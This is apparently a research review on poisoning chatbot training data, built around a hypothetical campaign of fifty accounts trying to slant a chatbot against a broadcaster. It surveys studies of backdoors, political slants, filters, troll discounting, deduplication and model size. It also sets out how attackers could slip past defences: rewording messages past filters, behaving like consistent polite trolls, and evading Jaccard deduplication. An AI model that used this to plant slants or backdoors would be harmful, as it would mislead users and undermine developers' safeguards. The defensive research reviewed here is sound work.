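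OpenAI could search for the word "goblin" and compare replies to the same task with and without it. Even so, it first saw the pattern in November but found the cause only after GPT-5.5 had started training. A political slant might be harder to trace, because it doesn't depend on any particular word.

### Learning from what users say next

Newer research tries to learn from conversations without any ratings. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the message that a user sends after a reply. They show the model this message and measure how it would have changed the probability of each token in the reply:

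$$A_t = \log M_\theta(r_t \mid c,\, u,\, r_{<t}) - \log M_\theta(r_t \mid c,\, r_{<t})$$

Here $c$ is the conversation so far, $u$ is the user's next message, and $M_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives the $t$-th token of the reply, $r_t$. Training makes tokens with a positive $A_t$ more likely and tokens with a negative $A_t$ less likely. In one example, a user asks for a yes or no and gets a whole sentence. After the user complains, training makes the unnecessary words less likely.

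Researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations, with about 50,000 follow-up messages. Qwen3-8B improved slightly on every test they used. For example, its score for following instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0 per cent. The tests had no direct connection to the conversations, so the model learned something general from what ordinary users had written. But these users had not coordinated, and their conversations covered many subjects.

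The method could give the fifty accounts more influence than they would have if the chatbot were trained to imitate its own replies. Imitation would reinforce any defence of the broadcaster that the chatbot gave, whereas under this method a user's angry objection could make that defence less likely next time, if the objection would have changed the model's answer. The formula does not distinguish a sincere correction from one that fifty accounts have agreed on. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test political persuasion, so it is unclear how far such pressure would carry over to other subjects.

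Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* that updating a model on a user's own messages during a session weakened its safety training for that session. Most of the effect disappeared when the updates used harmless or unrelated text.

### Filtering the conversations

A filter that detects the poison can remove most of its effect. Weeks and colleagues tested filters against their most effective attack on the BART model, with 30 per cent of conversations poisoned. They then repeated the test with an attacker who reworded messages to get past a similar filter. Each cell gives the rate of toxic replies to harmless prompts, followed by the rate for toxic prompts.

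| Defence | Original attack | Reworded attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22%, 61% | 19%, 57% |
| Filter before training | 0%, 6% | 8%, 37% |
| Filter before training and on every reply | 0%, 5% | 2%, 18% |

A filter can also miss content it wasn't trained to detect. When the researchers trained one only on insults, it caught 70 per cent of the BART attacker's toxic messages, down from 97 per cent. A toxicity filter would probably catch almost none of the two hundred polite conversations about the broadcaster.

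Filtering alone also left a lot of toxicity in Llama-2-Chat. After training on the subtler examples, the model gave toxic replies to 60 per cent of toxic prompts. The best filter that Cheruvu and colleagues tested lowered this only to 44 per cent, and OpenAI's moderation service lowered it to 53 per cent. Their full defence replaces each flagged reply with a safe one, then trains the model to prefer the safe version. With the best filter, this lowered the rate to about 3 per cent. In the simulation of dialogue-based learning, the full defence cut toxic replies to toxic prompts from 55 per cent to below 1 per cent against the reworded attack.

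This defence can make up for an imperfect filter only up to a point. When Cheruvu and colleagues made their filter miss 85 per cent of the most common kind of toxic example, the rate was 46 per cent. To use the defence against a political campaign, a company would have to recognise at least some of the campaign's conversations, then decide what the chatbot should have answered. That decision is much harder for an opinion about a broadcaster than for an insult.

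### Discounting hostile users

Conversations that look harmless one at a time may look suspicious together, so a company could judge users by their whole record. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this at Meta in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, using a classifier that learned to recognise unsafe messages from users' labels. Half the simulated users were honest, and the other half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time.

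One of their methods gives each labelled message $x$ the score

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, g(U(x) \setminus x)$$

Here $f(x)$ measures how well a message's label agrees with the prediction of a model trained on other messages, and $g$ is the average of $f$ over the user's remaining messages. The weight $\alpha$ determines how much the message's own $f$ counts. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and a doubtful message has an $f$ of 0.6. If the user's other messages average 0.2, the message scores 0.4, but if they average 0.9, it scores 0.75. A threshold between these scores would remove the message in the first case and keep it in the second.

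With no defence in place, the trolls raised the classifier's error rate from 4 to 31 per cent. Checking each message separately reduced it to 19 per cent, and the score above reduced it to 15. The best method dropped the most suspicious users and then removed doubtful messages from the rest, which cut the rate to 12 per cent. Looking at the whole record also made it easier to spot trolls in 81 real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta had released to the public.

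None of the defences improved on ordinary training against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls, who send only unsafe messages that are hard to recognise and label all of them safe. Ordinary training had an error rate of 21 per cent with these users, and dropping suspicious users raised it to 38 per cent. The fifty accounts would resemble these trolls, since each conversation is polite and consistent with the account's other three. If every conversation had an $f$ of 0.9, the average would be 0.9, and the company would keep them all.

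Comparing accounts with each other might work better than judging each one by its own record. If fifty new accounts all bring up the same broadcaster, argue for the same conclusion and approve the same kind of reply, the pattern is unusual even if each account looks normal. Neither Ju and colleagues nor Weeks and colleagues tested this kind of defence. The company would also have to track which account each conversation came from, which is harder if it separates chats from user IDs before training.

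Such a defence could also remove honest users. If a government announced cuts to the broadcaster, thousands of people might start similar conversations in the same week. A company that discarded those conversations as a coordinated campaign would make its chatbot less responsive to a real change in public opinion. A method that trusts users more when they agree with everyone else would also discount people with unusual political views, whether or not they were working together.

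## How do the number, repetition and variety of examples affect what is learned?

A few hundred examples can teach a model a narrow behaviour that depends on a trigger, even in a very large training set. Nobody has shown that so few can give it a political slant on ordinary questions, where the amount of other data seems to matter much more. Repeating one text mainly helps a model recite it. Training on several wordings of a fact usually helps it answer new questions, but so far researchers have tested this only with questions about that same fact.

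The phrase "repeated exposure" can describe several different cases. The fifty accounts could hold two hundred different conversations, paste one conversation two hundred times, or write twenty and send each ten times. The poison count is two hundred in all three cases. If the company then trains on its whole dataset five times, the poisoned and clean conversations are both repeated five times, so the poison ratio stays the same.

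### The 250-document result

In the best-known experiment on the number of poisoned examples, Souly, Rando and colleagues pre-trained 72 models from scratch (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the larger ones mostly trained on proportionally more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. The goal was a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

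The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, which had 600 million parameters. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens, compared with 0.0035 per cent of the smallest's.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the trigger to work more than 80 per cent of the time. They fitted a formula to the results:

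$$\text{success rate} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. The constants are rounded, so the formula is a better guide to the trend than to exact numbers. It implies that if the dataset is a hundred times larger, an attack needs only about a sixth more poisoned examples to keep the same 80 per cent success rate.

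The required number varies, though. In the dataset of 1,000, it fell from 90 to 20 when the researchers raised the learning rate (which sets how far each training step moves the weights) sixteenfold. For a backdoor in models that operate software tools, *SilentCall* (2026) also found that the count mattered rather than the ratio, but no attack worked with fewer than 750 examples.

Later training can also weaken a backdoor. After Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned GPT-3.5 on at least 100 German questions with English answers, the trigger worked less than 30 per cent of the time.

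### Why a backdoor is not a general stance

A successful backdoor generalises very little. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger made of three Latin-sounding words. The model still refused without the trigger, and it usually refused when a similar-looking phrase replaced the trigger. If the two hundred conversations had an effect like this, the chatbot would attack the broadcaster only after one particular phrase, and its treatment of state schools would not change.

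Backdoors are also easier to plant because ordinary data does not contradict them. Hardly anyone else writes the trigger, so no other example teaches the model what to do after it. A slant on ordinary questions has to compete with everything else in the training data about the same subjects. The rough calculation for poisoned ratings in the previous section left this competition out. Suppose that each of $n$ poisoned examples pushes the model towards the slant by $g$, and each of $m$ relevant ordinary examples pushes it back by $h$. With learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$, the net push is

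$$\frac{\eta}{B}\,(n g - m h)$$

For a nonsense trigger, $m$ is close to zero and only the number of poisoned conversations matters, but for a slant, $m$ grows with the dataset. If 1% of a million ordinary conversations touch on public institutions, $m$ is 10,000, and those conversations cancel the 200 poisoned ones even if each has only a fiftieth of the effect. In reality, $h$ would depend on how far the slant had already developed, but the relevant comparison is still between the poisoned conversations and other conversations on related subjects.

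The limited evidence on slants that appear without a trigger is consistent with this. Graham and colleagues' 200 right-leaning economics answers lost most of their effect when mixed with 200 ordinary ones, although the number of poisoned answers stayed the same. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) trained models to favour Catholicism without a trigger, and found that 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as the same proportion in a larger set, 4,000 among 10,000.

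### Two hundred conversations in three training sets

The closest political test with a small share of poisoned examples comes from *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned models on 5,000 examples, of which between 25 and 100 answered questions about Joe Biden as a hostile Fox News personality would. The rest were passages from books. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 and GPT-4o had nearly the highest possible bias score. The 50 test questions were new but also about Biden, so the result shows a habit learned for that topic. The researchers did not report whether the models' answers also became biased against other Democrats or, say, environmental regulation.

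The table shows what share two hundred conversations would make up of training sets of three sizes, and how close any experiment has come to each case.

| Size of training set | Poison ratio | Nearest test of a backdoor or false claim | Nearest test of a political slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10% | Hillel and colleagues, with the same count and ratio | Graham and colleagues, with 200 in 400 |
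| 10,000 | 2% | Souly and colleagues, with under 100 in 10,000 | Chen and colleagues, with 1,000 at about 2%; Bowen and colleagues, with 100 in 5,000, tested on one politician |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02% | Souly and colleagues, at lower ratios in pre-training, but with at most 100,000 examples in fine-tuning | None |

No experiment in the last column combines a count of two hundred, a ratio of 10 per cent or less and a test on other topics.

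A campaign needs far more accounts to poison a large training set if the outcome depends on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number. If the number decides the outcome, the same fifty accounts are as effective in a set of a million conversations as in a set of 10,000. If the campaign has to maintain a proportion of 2 per cent, it needs 20,000 conversations in the larger set, which would take 5,000 accounts with four conversations each.

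A tiny share of the training data can also be a large number of examples. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) created a preference for one brand over another, without a trigger, when poison made up 0.001 per cent of the pre-training text. But their largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so that percentage amounted to about 520,000 tokens of poison, or very roughly ten thousand short questions and answers.

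### When ordinary data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can even make poisoned examples more effective, if the clean examples are similar but lack the trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* using outdated bird names, which can make a model behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 requests for a bird's name, each beginning with the name Michael and answered with an outdated name. When they asked general questions that mentioned Michael, only 8 per cent of the answers had a nineteenth-century character. After they added 20,000 requests from James or Alice to the training data, answered with current names, the figure rose to 72 per cent. It stayed low for questions that mentioned anyone else.

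The explanation they propose is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous on their own. The old-fashioned answers could be due to Michael or simply to the subject of birds, and a model that learns to associate them with birds has no reason to change when Michael asks about something else. The clean examples rule out the subject, which leaves Michael. In a simple statistical model, the strength of the behaviour after the trigger is

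$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the subject and to the trigger. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L = 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean ones raises this to 0.76, whereas unrelated ones leave it at 0.03. With only two hundred poisoned examples, $L$ cannot exceed 0.12, however much clean data the company adds.

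In the experiments, too, poisoning took effect only above a minimum number of examples. In one, a teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model, trained on these poisoned lists mixed with 100,000 clean ones, began to answer Michael in German only when there were about 500 or more poisoned lists.

In the two hundred conversations, the phrase "state money" might serve the same function as Michael. Ordinary conversations about the broadcaster that lack the phrase might then make the backdoor stronger and narrower. A company could therefore train a test model on only the suspicious conversations, find nothing wrong, and still get a backdoor when it trains on the full dataset.

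### The same text many times

Repeating a text in the training data reliably makes a model more likely to reproduce it, according to the research that *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews. Removing duplicates reduces memorisation and often improves the model in other ways.

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) measured how repetition affects memorisation by inserting book passages, biographies and test questions into pre-training data between 0 and 256 times. Unlike in the 250-document result, dataset size mattered. A model trained on 500 billion tokens generally memorised a text less well than one trained on 100 billion tokens with the same number of copies.

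Forgetting may explain the difference. When Wei and colleagues put all the copies in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not memorised them. In a larger dataset, the copies are further apart, so the model has more time to forget one before it is trained on the next. A backdoor may be forgotten more slowly because little of the text in between contains its trigger, though training on clean data eventually weakens backdoors too.

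Memorised text is also hard for a model to use outside its original setting. After 16 copies of a biography, the larger of the two model sizes could fill in a missing detail almost perfectly if the prompt included the rest of the biography, but its accuracy fell considerably if the prompt gave only the person's name. The problem was even clearer with test questions that the models had seen in a multiple-choice format. When Wei and colleagues asked the same questions in a fill-in-the-blank format, accuracy fell as the number of copies increased.

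### One fact in many wordings

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) compared repetition with variety directly. They trained Qwen3 models on invented facts, such as that a certain metal melts when cooled below −10 °C. In one version, a model saw the same sentence repeatedly in two fixed formats. In the other, it saw 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and short scenarios in which the fact had some consequence.

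They then asked the models new questions, such as whether a container made of this metal would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. They scored the answers both leniently, counting any that stated the fact, and strictly, counting only those that answered the question. After training on the repeated sentence, the lenient score was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than the strict one, so the models often stated the fact without applying it to the question. After training on varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

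When O'Neill and colleagues extended the repeated training to 192 steps, the models still recalled the fact well but did not get consistently better at applying it. Variety helped even without worked scenarios, since 24 differently worded questions that only asked the model to state the fact reduced the gap from 27 points to 5.

Varied examples also helped the models remember earlier facts when they learned twenty one after another. At the end, models trained on repeated sentences answered 1 per cent of questions about the earlier facts correctly, compared with 46 per cent for those trained on varied examples. In a further experiment, models retained an earlier fact about equally well whether they had first learned it from one sentence or from many, but they largely forgot it if the training that followed was repetitive. The lasting effect of the two hundred conversations might therefore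 depend more on what the company trains on next than on how the group worded its messages.

Other studies also mostly found that variety helps, with some exceptions. *Facts in Stats* (2025) reports that models generalise less well beyond their training data when each fact appears in only a few sentence patterns. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), verbatim repetition helped up to about 20 exposures and then made performance worse, while paraphrases kept helping up to about 40. This applied only to models with at least 7 billion weights. Paraphrases slightly harmed a model with 1 billion, and with very large training batches they had no consistent advantage at any model size. Wei and colleagues found that paraphrased biographies helped their larger model recall details from a name alone, but paraphrased exam questions did not help models answer the original questions.

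There is therefore fairly good evidence that repetition strengthens memory and variety favours transfer, as long as "transfer" means using a learned fact to answer new questions about it. For the broadcaster, this corresponds to the question about its pension fund, which tests for a topic habit. None of these studies checked whether varied wording makes an opinion about one institution spread to another. The contrast between the varied questions about music and the single question about sports teams is at most a hint that it does.

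What the model learns also depends on which features of the examples vary. Two hundred wordings of one complaint about the broadcaster give the model examples of hostility only to the broadcaster. If the group also complained about schools, hospitals and libraries, the slant would probably be broader, but the model would have less generalising to do because the training data would already include many of the cases the general rule covers.

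### What one pasted slogan would teach

A group that pastes one slogan into two hundred conversations is mostly training the chatbot to memorise it. The chatbot might learn to complete the slogan when someone starts it. If the research on facts also applies to opinions, the later copies would do little to help it make the same point in other words.

Removing exact duplicates would then eliminate almost all of the campaign. If all two hundred conversations in a set of 10,000 are identical, one remains, and the poison ratio drops from 2 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Slightly edited copies require a measure of similarity. Borkar and colleagues removed texts whose Jaccard similarity was at least 0.8. For two texts with sets of short word sequences $A$ and $B$, this is

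$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

or the share of all their sequences that appear in both. This catches a conversation with a few changed words. But suppose that two otherwise different conversations have 300 sequences each and the slogan accounts for 10 of them. Their similarity is only 10/590, or less than 0.02, so both would stay in the dataset. Graf and colleagues saw something similar in a simulation with comments on web pages. Removing duplicate documents made no difference to how many poisoned comments survived, presumably because each comment was a small part of a different page.

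A chatbot can give many different answers to the same message. If the company trains on the chatbot's replies, two hundred copies of a slogan could produce two hundred differently worded training examples. These would be harder to recognise as duplicates, and if most of them agreed with the slogan, they might teach the opinion better than the identical copies would. Nobody seems to have tested this.

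Developers can also add variety to poisoned text by accident, because some use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues simulated this, claims that one brand was better than another survived in 65 per cent of documents, but random characters of the kind used in gibberish backdoors survived in only about 1 per cent. Rewriting therefore protects well against gibberish, but it could turn many copies of a political slogan into many wordings of the same opinion.

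### Are larger models easier to poison?

Larger models memorise more of their training data. In Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, Borkar and colleagues found that the share of memorised texts grew in proportion to $N^{0.39}$ to $N^{0.83}$, depending on the dataset, where $N$ is the number of weights. At these rates, the largest model, which is 28 times the size of the smallest, would memorise about 4 to 16 times as many texts.

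The results on slants seem to conflict. Bowen and colleagues tested 24 open models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights and found that larger ones usually picked up more of the hostility to Biden. The average effect of size was modest. After five passes through the data, a model ten times larger scored about 0.09 higher on what appears to be a 0-to-1 scale, and after one pass the difference was not statistically significant. In the Gemma 2 family, larger models were less affected.

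Graf and colleagues found that the effect was smaller in larger models, but only after further training. They pre-trained models on text that included many repetitions of 40 short questions and answers favouring one brand in a pair, such as Citroen over Renault. Then they fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and tested them on 20 new questions about the same brands. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, a poisoned model favoured the promoted brand than a clean model of the same size did, when poison made up 0.1 per cent of the pre-training tokens.

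| Number of weights | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The stage at which the poison was added could explain much of the disagreement. Bowen and colleagues poisoned the last stage of training and tested the models straight afterwards. In the models that Graf and colleagues trained, the effect did not decline with size before the clean fine-tuning either. At the lowest poison ratio, 0.001 per cent, it rose from 3 points in the smallest model to 11 in the largest. Part of that rise may be due to the number of poisoned examples, since the largest model trained on twenty times as much text and therefore twenty times as much poison. If larger models learn more from a given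 set of examples, they may also learn more from the clean conversations that follow, which would explain why less of the brand preference remained.

The two studies also cover ranges of model size that do not overlap. A trend among models with under 1.3 billion weights may not continue in models the size of a commercial chatbot.

The type of behaviour probably matters too. A model may easily lose a slight preference between two car makers when it learns a new way of answering questions, whereas clean conversations contain nothing that would correct a backdoor with a rare trigger. Souly and colleagues cite research by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training better in larger models. A general political slant has no rare trigger to protect it, so in this respect it is more like the brand preference. If the company added the two hundred conversations to its pre-training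 data, later fine-tuning might remove most of their effect. If it used them in the last round of training before release, the results for Biden would be the better guide to their effect.
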